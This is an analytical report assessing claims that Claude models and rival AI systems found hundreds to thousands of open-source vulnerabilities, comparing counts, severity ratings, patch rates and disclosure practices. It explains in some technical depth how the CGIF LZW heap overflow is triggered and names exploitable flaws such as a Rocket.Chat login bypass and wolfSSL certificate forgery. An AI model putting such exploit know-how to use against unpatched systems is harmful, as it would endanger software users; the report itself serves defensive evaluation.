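No pair of colours recurs while it is in the table, so the encoder never uses its new entries and writes one code per pixel. The two extra clear codes bring the total to 12 codes, and the last two of the 12 fall outside the buffer. Eight pixels of the same colour would have fit, because the encoder would have needed only five codes for the pixels (for runs of one, two, three, one and one) and eight in all.

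In a real GIF the table has at most 4,096 entries. With 256 colours, the colours and the two special codes take up 258 of them, which leaves 3,838. The buffer overflows only if the encoder writes more extra clear codes than it saves by reusing table entries, so an image must reuse fewer than one entry for every 3,838 new ones to cause an overflow. A random image would repeat about 110 of the 65,536 possible pairs of colours before the table first filled up, which is too many, and ordinary pictures repeat far more.

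Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw could go undetected even with 100% line and branch coverage. A large, ordinary picture makes the encoder write pixel codes, add table entries, clear the table and start again, which covers all the relevant code. But compressing that picture also saves thousands of codes, so nothing overflows and the sanitizer reports no error. A coverage-guided fuzzer then has no new code left to reach. Carlini and colleagues were less surprised that Claude found the flaw than that it built an input that triggers it, which requires understanding how LZW fills its table.

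They summarise the error as an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. That is slightly too simple. CGIF had allowed for one code per pixel, and a GIF code can be longer than the pixel it replaces, so the actual mistake was smaller and easier to overlook.

Anthropic's record also contradicts the February report on two points. It credits the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April, not Opus 4.6. It also says the flaw was found by reading code and was "not yet dynamically reproduced", although the February report had highlighted Claude's working proof of concept. This second contradiction may be clerical, because Anthropic created the record in late March, two months after the fix, and left the reproduction field empty. The web page may print a standard sentence whenever that field is empty. The credit to Mythos Preview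 could be a similar mistake. If the credit is correct, one of the three examples chosen to show what Opus 4.6 could do came from another model.

According to the record, Claude found the flaw on 18 December 2025, seven weeks before the announcement. Anthropic sent it to the maintainer on 19 January 2026, and a patch came out the same day. Nearly all of the month between discovery and patch passed inside Anthropic, so the bottleneck in this case was the people checking the reports.

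### The argument over the announcement

Shortly before the report came out, Stenberg had ended curl's bug bounty after a flood of false reports, many of them written by chatbots, and people in both Hacker News discussions brought this up. Some dismissed the announcement as an advertisement, while others asked for specific evidence. One commenter in the discussion *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* wanted the full list of CVEs with their severity scores, and pointed out that Anthropic might have picked its examples to impress. The same person had checked the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with each model, for more detail and found only a reference back to the report. Another would have preferred five to ten cases, each with the full process and the maintainers' response.

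That last request seems right. Carlini and colleagues chose their three cases from flaws that maintainers had already patched, and chose them to show what language models can do that other tools can't, so nobody can use them to estimate the quality of the other 497. If anything, the OpenSC case is a bad sign, since showcase examples should be stronger than average.

Critics also thought the flaws were too easy to find. In lebovic's (2026) discussion of *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, one participant asked whether searching for `strcat` now counted as the forefront of cybersecurity. Schneier (2026) called the results amazing in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, but one reader replied that Ghostscript is so old and convoluted that any tool would find something in it, and wanted to see an AI tool beat standard code scanners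 on a curated benchmark. Another argued that Claude had only found new examples of known types of flaw.

These objections are partly right about OpenSC. A text search for `strcat` takes seconds, and the difficult part is deciding which of the results can overflow. It's unclear whether Claude got that part right. The objections are weaker for the other two. A search for dangerous functions would not have found the CGIF flaw, because the code contains no suspicious call, only a sum with a missing term. The flaw was a heap overflow, which is a very familiar type, but attackers can still use familiar types of flaw to break into a system.

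The best-known reply came from Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose comments Willison (2026) published three days after the announcement. Ptacek wrote that the vulnerability researchers he talked to did not think it was a joke. He suspected that no other problem in software engineering suits language models so well, because flaws follow patterns, there is a huge public collection of past examples to learn from, and a program gives immediate feedback when an attempt succeeds or fails. He also asked why anyone would think the AI companies were faking such results when they had more than enough money to pay for real ones. On Hacker News he vouched for Carlini, who had written a large part of Microcorruption, a respected series of hacking puzzles.

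Ptacek's argument makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the findings. But the more careful critics were asking instead how many of the 500 were as serious as Anthropic said, and neither Carlini's reputation nor the suitability of the problem can settle that. lebovic agreed that the report was light on details and read like marketing, but described Opus 4.6 as a real step up for security research. The day before, the model had found a real vulnerability in another AI company's public interface after more than 100 uninterrupted tool calls, which earlier models would have needed a lot of prodding to do.

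Opinion among security researchers moved towards Ptacek over the following weeks. On 30 March he published an essay, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. Jericho (2026) agreed with him in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, complaining only that he had left out another major change in the field. But by then researchers had newer results, including Carlini's work on the Linux kernel, so the shift in opinion doesn't confirm the February count.

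### Three patches, no CVEs

Carlini and colleagues did not link to the patches for their three examples, but readers found them within a day or so by searching the projects' code. On 20 February, Joe Malcolm posted *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (2026) to oss-security, a mailing list where developers discuss flaws in open-source software. He wrote that none of the three flaws seemed to have a CVE identifier. Only the CGIF fix had reached an official release, version 0.5.1.

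| Software | Fix in the project's code | Fix in a release by 20 February | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostscript | Yes | No; latest release from September 2025 | None found |
| OpenSC | Yes | No; latest release was 0.26.1 | None found |
| CGIF | Yes | Yes, in 0.5.1 | None found |

Anthropic had described the three flaws as patched, and the projects had fixed them in their own code, but most people install official releases. The latest Ghostscript release on 20 February still contained the flawed code, two weeks after Anthropic had publicly explained where the problem came from. OpenSC had released version 0.27.0 by the end of March, presumably with the `strcat` change.

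Malcolm wondered whether the missing CVEs meant the maintainers disagreed about the findings' importance. That seems likely for OpenSC but less likely for Ghostscript, whose patch refers to a bug report that the developers had kept private, as projects often do with security problems. CGIF is a small library, and small projects often fix flaws without requesting a CVE. The fixes and Anthropic's description were already public, so the usual reason for delaying a CVE, to avoid alerting attackers before a fix is ready, did not apply to any of the three.

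On the same day, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a product based on this work. It now claimed "over 500 vulnerabilities", dropping "high-severity", and said it was still working through triage and disclosure with maintainers. In the first report, Anthropic had said that it had "found and validated" the 500. The two statements are compatible if triage means the maintainers' own sorting of the reports, but they could also mean that some of the checking was unfinished.

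Later accounts also broadened the claim about how long the flaws had gone undetected. The first report said that some had gone undetected for decades, and the product announcement said this of all 500. VentureBeat then reported that more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities had survived decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues had said only that some of the projects had been fuzzed on that scale, and their OpenSC example was in code that fuzzers rarely reached.

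### Forty CVEs by mid-April

In mid-April the security company VulnCheck searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 were for flaws in Anthropic's own software or in tools that connect to it. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners with finding flaws in other people's software. None of the 40 concerned Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF.

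Firefox accounted for 28 of the 40, and the encryption library wolfSSL for nine. The remaining three were in the web server NGINX Plus, the operating system FreeBSD and OpenSSL. Few of the 12 flaws outside Firefox could have come directly from the February search. Calif, a security company that was running its own campaign with Claude, shares the credit for eight of the wolfSSL flaws and the one in NGINX Plus. VulnCheck links the FreeBSD flaw to Mythos Preview. That leaves one wolfSSL flaw, credited to Carlini, and the OpenSSL flaw, credited jointly to an Anthropic researcher and two people from another company, Aisle.

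Ten weeks after the announcement, at most 40 of the 500 flaws had a public identifier that named Anthropic, and perhaps only two did if the Firefox flaws were not part of the 500. Of the 40, 36 have a severity score of 7.0 or more, which counts as high or critical.

The low number is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim. VulnCheck could find only records that mention Anthropic, and the organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credits inconsistently or not at all. The count was also taken in mid-April, less than 90 days after the announcement, a period that ended on 6 May. Anthropic had still to send many of the reports when it made the announcement. Carlini and colleagues doubted that the usual 90 days would remain workable given the speed and volume of flaws found by AI. The count does show that the public could still check only a small part of the 500 in mid-April.

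### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic never published a list of the projects that Claude searched. Finding 500 flaws in ten neglected libraries would suggest a very different ability from finding one flaw in each of 500 well-tested projects. One person who replied to dangoodin asked how popular the projects were, since a critical flaw in curl could affect millions of people but the same flaw in software with a single user would harm only that person. Carlini and colleagues say that the projects included some of the best-tested in existence, but they don't say how many of the 500 flaws were in those projects.

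The running time and the cost are missing too. The CGIF record shows that the search was under way by mid-December, so it lasted at least several weeks, but the record doesn't show how many copies of Claude ran at once. This is the most serious gap when comparing the search with earlier efforts. DARPA's seven finalists spent about $359,000 between them, under a time limit. If Anthropic spent many times as much, its higher count could come largely from a bigger search, but if it spent less, the model must have improved a lot.

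Anthropic also did not say how many candidates its reviewers had rejected. Another participant in Goodin's discussion asked how many false positives the human experts had checked to find the real flaws. A tool that is right half the time may be usable for a project with its own security staff, but volunteers could find it a nuisance. Anthropic first gave candidate counts in its later disclosure ledger, which combines findings from several Claude models and does not list the February search separately.

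Anthropic did not explain who rated the 500 flaws high-severity, or by what standard. According to Axios, they ranged from flaws that could crash a system to flaws that could corrupt memory. A flaw that only crashes a program on the user's own computer would usually be rated medium. Only the CGIF record shows where a rating came from. In it, Anthropic entered Claude's own rating, "high", and left the spaces for the outside firm's and the maintainer's ratings blank.

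## April to November 2026: counts in the thousands, and few patches

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, about 50 organisations that run or maintain important software got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, most of these partners had each found hundreds of high-severity or critical flaws in their own software within a month, and together the partners had found more than 10,000. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Outsiders can check few of the partners' results, because much of the code is private and the partners have published few details.

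Anthropic itself also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published much more about this search than about the one in February. A public dashboard counts the findings at each stage, and a ledger lists every finding the company has reported or plans to report.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. These are Anthropic's totals for that day, with the share that each stage represents:

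| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged real |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
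| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 reports skipped outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may include false positives, so the 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 findings the firms judged to be real.

The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not reported. Some are duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

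Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patches rose by 532, or about three a day, while the number of reports from Anthropic rose by about 21 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 findings that were still open, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual backlog is smaller, because false positives need no patch and maintainers will decide to leave some real bugs unfixed.

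In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high-severity and critical flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since become much weaker, because the window for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May had ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about 60% of them would still have been open in November.

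Anthropic also said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high-severity or critical flaw. That average can't include flaws that were still unpatched.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches, writing that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that nobody could say so without the missing data. The objection about details was fair in June, but there is an innocent explanation for the low number of patches, since maintainers had been complaining for months that they couldn't keep up.

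### What the hashes prove

Anthropic can't describe an unpatched flaw in public without helping attackers, so the ledger first shows only a hash of it. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic records each finding in a fixed format, which includes the project, the location of the faulty code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings and a hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic then runs the record through a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the resulting 128-character string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the flaw without guessing the whole record exactly.

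Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the record too. Anyone can then download it and compute the hash with a few lines of Python:

```python
import hashlib
record = open("finding.json", "rb").read()
print(hashlib.sha3_512(record).hexdigest())
```

Changing a single word of the record, such as a severity rating from "medium" to "high", would produce a string completely different from the one in the ledger.

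The hash proves that a finding existed by a certain date only if an outsider can show when the hash appeared. The dates in the ledger's "Date committed" column come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so the safest evidence is a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger had no updates between 22 May and late August. If a flaw was found in June and first listed in August, the hash proves only that Anthropic had it by August.

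Anthropic has a rule that it never removes a hash from the ledger. Otherwise it could commit to thousands of doubtful findings and quietly delete the bad ones. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger with a label, so outsiders can count them.

By 2 November the dashboard listed 95 of the 230 CVE records for its findings. These public entries include many kinds of flaw besides memory corruption, the focus of the February search. An attacker could bypass the login in the chat server Rocket.Chat and get administrator permissions. A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL could let an attacker forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for this flaw.

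### Looking for the February 500

The ledger's hashes cannot confirm Anthropic's February claim of 500 flaws, because the first ones appeared on 22 May, 15 weeks after the announcement.

Counting findings by discovery date would not give a reliable total for Opus 4.6 either. The dashboard covers findings from 1 November 2025 onwards, and Anthropic publishes each finding's discovery date once it has sent the report, so a reader could count the entries dated before 5 February. But that count would include findings from an early version of Mythos Preview, and the dashboard has no filter for the model. The CGIF flaw, which Carlini and colleagues presented as the work of Opus 4.6, has a December date and a record that credits Mythos Preview. The count would also miss any of the 500 that Anthropic had decided not to report. The records now label the dates "Discovered or logged", so some are not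 really discovery dates.

The 500 flaws from February therefore can't be traced through the ledger. Some may well be in it, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which ones or how many of them have patches.

### A 94% true positive rate and an 11% confirmation rate

The true positive rate of 94.2% includes duplicates, as well as bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Suppose Claude finds a buffer overflow in a small program that a project uses only for its own tests. A firm can confirm the overflow, so it counts as a true positive, even though no attacker can reach it and the maintainer may not care. Anthropic accepts that the rate is only a rough measure of impact and calls the number of patches more reliable.

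Curl's maintainers applied a stricter standard to their 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They accepted 41 as real problems but only five as vulnerabilities, a true positive rate of 11%. If the firms had reviewed the same reports and accepted those 41 as real, the rate would have been 91%, close to the figure on the dashboard.

According to Stenberg, that 11% was lower than curl's 2026 average for vulnerability reports. Plain bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Claude hadn't exaggerated the severity of its findings, rating 44 low and one medium, but there was disagreement over whether they were security problems at all.

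Curl had also received five reports from Mythos Preview in the spring. Only one was a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). According to Garrity, the other four were one ordinary bug and three false positives. Five reports are too few to give a reliable rate, and curl has had far more scrutiny than most projects, so its remaining flaws are probably harder to find.

After Mythos found only one flaw in curl, other people went looking, and a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl update. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were of medium severity and 14 were low, and that one had been in the code for 25 years. Most of these flaws were presumably there when Mythos searched, which suggests that one search can miss a lot. There is little other evidence of how much the model misses in ordinary software.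 The 18 fixes don't show that another model would have done better, because many people and tools contributed to finding the flaws.

By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them. In a project like curl, a search focused on memory corruption, like February's, would therefore miss most of the vulnerabilities people are now reporting.

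### Who decides what is severe

In May Anthropic published figures for findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. Of those real findings, they agreed that 1,094 (62.4% of all those checked) were high or critical, and they rated the other 493 (28.1%) lower.

Reviewers agreed with Claude's rating for 69% of the 1,587 findings that turned out to be real. Those findings are the right comparison for the 500 flaws from February, which Anthropic's researchers had already validated. If Claude also rated the February flaws, as it did for CGIF, and its ratings were about as accurate, roughly 345 of the 500 would have kept their high rating. This is only a guess, because the model was different and Anthropic never said who rated the 500.

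On 2 November, the dashboard's newer comparison covered 1,868 findings rated by both Claude and a firm. Claude had rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed in 1,373 cases, or 96%, up from 69% in the earlier comparison. The improvement may be partly real, but the newer comparison includes only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious findings first. If a firm rates a finding lower than Claude did, Anthropic is less likely to report it soon, so the comparison may omit it.

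Maintainers agree with Claude much less often. Garrity, of VulnCheck, looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, including which ones to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies' ratings are unreliable. But anyone can repeat the comparison from the public ledger.

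Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement and would do better with instructions from a specialist. He also complains that the ledger omits the separate scores that normally go into a severity rating, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first. He says this makes it hard to see why the ratings disagree. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to maintainers applying their own projects' rules, which Claude doesn't have when it assesses a bug.

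Both explanations are plausible. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also play down flaws in their own code. SQLite's developers, for instance, described the July 2025 flaw much more mildly than Google did.

### Totals that did not match

Garrity also found that several of Anthropic's numbers were inconsistent. In late August, the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also contained 82 CVEs and 77 GitHub advisories, while the separate lists of CVEs and advisories had 70 and 49 entries. Garrity wondered whether AI had helped compile the data without enough human checking.

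Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, so a public list can be shorter than the total. This explains part of the discrepancy, but not why two public lists of the same identifiers had different lengths.

The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202), which made Garrity doubt the true positive rate, then 91.4%. This argument is weaker because some withdrawn entries may not be retracted findings. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text, since the new text needs a new hash and a new entry. Duplicates don't lower the rate, because Anthropic's definition counts them as true positives.

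But Garrity was right to suspect that the ledger needed more checking. In August it listed only two findings as duplicates. In November, after finding many more, Anthropic lowered its totals for all reports, acknowledged reports and reports sent without outside review, but not its total for reports that an outside firm had reviewed. The duplicates therefore seem to have come mainly from findings sent without outside review, and maintainers had already spent time on some of the duplicates.

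Garrity found another 18 cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. He expects this to happen more often as unreported findings get older and other people find the same flaws.

### Maintainers who asked for a break

Even accurate reports take maintainers a lot of work. In slides for a talk on 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report to curl takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so much of the work is in understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a security problem. Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at this kind of judgement. He lists more than two dozen other projects struggling with the load, including the Linux kernel, Django, Git and Wireshark.

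The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, and a better tool would filter out many of the findings first, but the example shows why producing findings is so much easier than dealing with them.

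Anthropic accounts for only some of the bug reports that open-source maintainers receive. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. By March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some were getting hundreds at once. OpenClaw, a freely available agent, had let almost anyone search a project for bugs and submit the results automatically. Many senders couldn't answer follow-up questions about their reports.

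Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. No paying customer complained, and curl's maintainers finally had time to review new features. It was too early to say whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause, although Stenberg doubted it.

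The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVEs for many JavaScript projects, then took a break from 17 September to 6 October. No emergency came up during the break. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far, despite being closed for the last two weeks of the month.

### Faster fixes at Google and in a Microsoft pilot

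Patches arrive much faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also fixes them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that versions 149 and 150 of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 in the earlier versions.

Early in 2026 Google built an agent system that uses Gemini to search Chrome's code for flaws. The agents read the code without running it, and they can consult a collection of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and its full history of changes. A separate "critic" agent judges the findings using files in which developers explain which parts of the program should not trust each other. Google runs the search repeatedly because the same model can find different flaws each time. One flaw it found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and would have let an attacker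 who had taken over a web page's process read files on the user's computer.

Other agents do much of the work that volunteers have to do by hand in smaller projects. They discard duplicates, reproduce each bug, rate it and send it to the right developer. One agent then writes several possible fixes, a critic agent chooses among them, and others write tests before the developer reviews the result.

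Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 bugs its own agents found. By March, outsiders had sent Chrome more bug reports than in all of 2025, so some of the increase came from them, and many were probably using AI too. The total also covers every level of severity. Still, Google had fixed all 1,072 bugs in released software, a much later stage than Anthropic's 500 had reached in February.

The number of security fixes per version has since fallen. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) of 25 August lists 327 in Chrome 152, and its update of 3 November lists 213 in Chrome 157. Google now releases a new version about every two weeks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it is running out of flaws to fix. An Anthropic employee working with Claude reported one of the critical flaws fixed in Chrome 157.

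In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product called Claude Security, its paying customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That was more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November, though Anthropic doesn't say how serious the customers' flaws were.

The pilot by GitHub and Microsoft tried to reduce the work for volunteers instead. Its 99 reports came from thousands of raw findings, according to Wolf and Cochran, so at most about one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out how to fix them. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one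 of the six projects, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report took 30 minutes to an hour, and that the pilot's reports made the work much more efficient.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. Microsoft's 59 Linux kernel reports led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). In both cases more than half of the reports led to a fix, compared with an eighth of Anthropic's.

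Part of that difference may come from the choice of projects. The six in the pilot had all received money from a GitHub security fund, and the Linux kernel has many paid developers, while Anthropic reported flaws to 680 projects of all kinds. The careful checking is also slow. Microsoft's researchers spent about two days on each project, and at that pace a team would need more than five years to check 680.

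## The four efforts compared on scale, autonomy and verification

The GitHub pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, while Anthropic sent most of its reports without outside review. The four original announcements, published between August 2025 and February 2026, differ in similar ways. The table below describes each effort as of the day it was announced. "Unpublished" marks anything the organisation had not released by then.

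| Effort | Date | Model | Code searched | Starting point | What people did | Who checked, and how | Count and stage | CVEs then | Findings with public details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 4 August 2025 | Gemini, version unpublished | Open-source projects such as FFmpeg and Redis; amount unpublished | Unpublished | Reviewed and reported each finding; the rest unpublished | Agent reproduced each flaw, then a Google expert reviewed it | 20 reported, none fixed | None announced | 0 of 20 |
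| AI Cyber Challenge | 8 August 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | 24 projects, about 9.6 million lines | Working builds, fuzzing harnesses and, in delta scans, the changed lines | Built the systems and prepared the targets; gave no help during the run | Organisers reran the inputs | 18 real flaws, disclosure under way; also 54 of 63 planted flaws | None announced | 0 of 18 |
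| Aardvark | October 2025 | GPT-5 | Open-source projects; names and amount unpublished | The repository and its history | Reviewed reports and patches | Sandbox test, then an OpenAI engineer, then the CVE programme | 10 with identifiers; number reported unpublished | 10 | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open-source projects; full list and amount unpublished | Latest code and standard tools | Chose targets, validated findings, wrote the first patches | Crash or sanitizer report, then Claude, then Anthropic's staff or outside researchers | More than 500 "found and validated", reporting just begun | Unpublished | 3 of more than 500 |

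Together, the announcements report about 550 real flaws but describe only three in any detail. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reported that Google was withholding details until the projects had patched the flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* likewise said more information would follow once disclosure was complete.

Only DARPA disclosed how much code the systems in its contest analysed, and its figure of 54 million lines is too high. The project sizes given by Zhang and colleagues add up to about 9.6 million lines if each project is counted once. DARPA seems to have counted a project again for every challenge that used it. Wireshark, for example, has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges.

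### Why the ratios don't measure ability

Anthropic's 500 is 25 times Google's 20, about 28 times the contest's 18 and 50 times OpenAI's 10. By the same arithmetic, Big Sleep was twice as good as Aardvark, although Google's 20 were unfixed reports and OpenAI's ten already had identifiers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cautions that counts of disclosed flaws reflect discovery, validation and the decision to publish. A headline count is therefore roughly a product of three things:

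count = flaws in the code searched × share found × share that reach the counted stage

Only the share of flaws that a tool finds depends much on its ability. Suppose two equally good tools each find 10% of the flaws in the code they search. One searches code with 10,000 flaws and finds 1,000, and its owner counts the 500 that reviewers have validated. The other searches code with 1,000 flaws and finds 100, and its owner counts only the 10 that have CVE identifiers. The first tool's count is 50 times the second's.

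The real efforts differed in all three terms. DARPA's contest used projects that OSS-Fuzz was set up to test, so many easy flaws should already have been removed. Anthropic never listed its targets, so the flaws Claude found may have been easier or harder to find than those in the contest.

The share of flaws found depends on time and money as well as on the model. The seven systems in DARPA's contest ran for 143 hours at a cost of $359,000, and searched mainly for planted flaws. Anthropic's search lasted at least seven weeks, about eight times as long, and used an unknown number of copies of Claude at an unknown cost. Google and OpenAI published neither the duration nor the cost of their open-source searches.

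The stage at which each effort counts flaws may matter most. By November 2026, Anthropic's later programme had sent 5,087 reports, and maintainers and others had issued 230 CVE records for its findings, equal to 4.5% of the reports. At that rate, the 500 flaws from February would produce about 23 CVEs, which is 2.3 times Aardvark's ten rather than 50 times. The 23 is probably too low, because many of the reports were recent and serious flaws are more likely to get an identifier. But it suggests that most of the 50-fold difference comes from counting at different stages.

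However, Anthropic counted only flaws that it considered high-severity, while Google's 20 ranged from low to high and most of the contest's real flaws were minor. If Anthropic's ratings were right, its 500 flaws matter more than the same number from the other efforts would.

### Fairer pairs

Google's 20 and Anthropic's 500 are the most comparable of the headline numbers. Both count flaws in real software that a person at the company had checked, so the main problem in comparing them is severity. A search of Firefox gives some idea of how many of the 500 might meet a strict standard. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 spent two weeks on nearly 6,000 of the browser's C++ files, and that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14, or one in eight of the reports, as high-severity.

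If only one in eight of the 500 were truly high-severity, about 62 would remain, or three times Google's 20. That estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic had not presented all 112 Firefox reports as high-severity. If instead all 500 were truly high-severity and only half of Google's 20 were, the ratio would be 50. The plausible range for this pair is therefore about 3 to 50.

The contest systems' later work is a better comparison with Anthropic's than their contest results are. By February 2026, FuzzingBrain, a university team, had reported 62 real flaws and rated 22 of them high or critical. Anthropic's count of high-severity flaws from the same month is 23 times as large. Both groups rated their own findings and searched ordinary software, but FuzzingBrain covered 26 projects, and Anthropic's advantage could come mostly from searching more code.

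The gap is much smaller at later stages. OpenAI counted 14 CVEs in March 2026, and in mid-April VulnCheck found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, nearly three times as many. However, perhaps only two of those 40 came from the February search. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of Anthropic's findings and merged 472 fixes from Trail of Bits' work with OpenAI, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio is 4.4 if OpenAI's own figure of 143 accepted patches is correct.

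In counts taken soon after discovery, Anthropic's totals are between 3 and 50 times those of the other efforts. In counts of identifiers and patches, they range from a seventh of the others' totals to a little over four times as many. None of these figures corrects for the size of the search, so they compare the organisations' output rather than the quality of their models.

### Autonomy at each step

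"Autonomous" can describe any of several steps between choosing a program and fixing it. The table below shows who did each one.

| Step | Big Sleep | AI Cyber Challenge | Aardvark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Researchers for SQLite; unpublished for the 20 | Organisers | Customers, or OpenAI for open source | Researchers |
| Choosing a method | Researchers for SQLite in 2024; unpublished for the 20 | Teams, before the run | OpenAI set the stages; the agent chose how to carry them out | Model |
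| Reproducing the flaw | Agent | System | Agent, in a sandbox | Model |
| Judging severity | Unpublished | Nobody | Agent, then an engineer | Model, then people; who set the final rating is unpublished |
| Reporting and patching | Google reported, maintainers patched | Systems patched, people reported | Codex patched, people reviewed and reported | People did both at first |

The efforts hardly differ in the first and third rows. According to what has been published, people chose the targets and a machine reproduced the flaws in all four efforts. Google said that its agent had "found and reproduced" each flaw without human intervention, as quoted by Slashdot, but the systems in DARPA's contest could also do this.

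The contest did not test whether systems could judge severity. A proof earned the same points whether the flaw let an attacker take over a server or merely crash it. The organisers did test a related skill by sending the systems 13 reports from static analysers, of which five were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that systems relying on proofs could confirm a correct report by triggering the flaw, but had no comparable way to refute a wrong one. Deciding that suspicious code is harmless therefore seems harder to automate than proving that it is dangerous. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish mainly used a language model to judge the reports, and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

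The AI Cyber Challenge's ban on human help looks the strictest of the four efforts' rules, but it applied only once the contest began. The teams had already spent a year building scaffolds. Shellphish's had 53 components and FuzzingBrain's had 23 strategies. The teams also went through three unscored rehearsals before the scored round, in which they found and fixed failures that would have lost them points. They never had to write a harness from nothing or work out how to build an unfamiliar project. Zhang and colleagues suggest including both tasks in a future contest.

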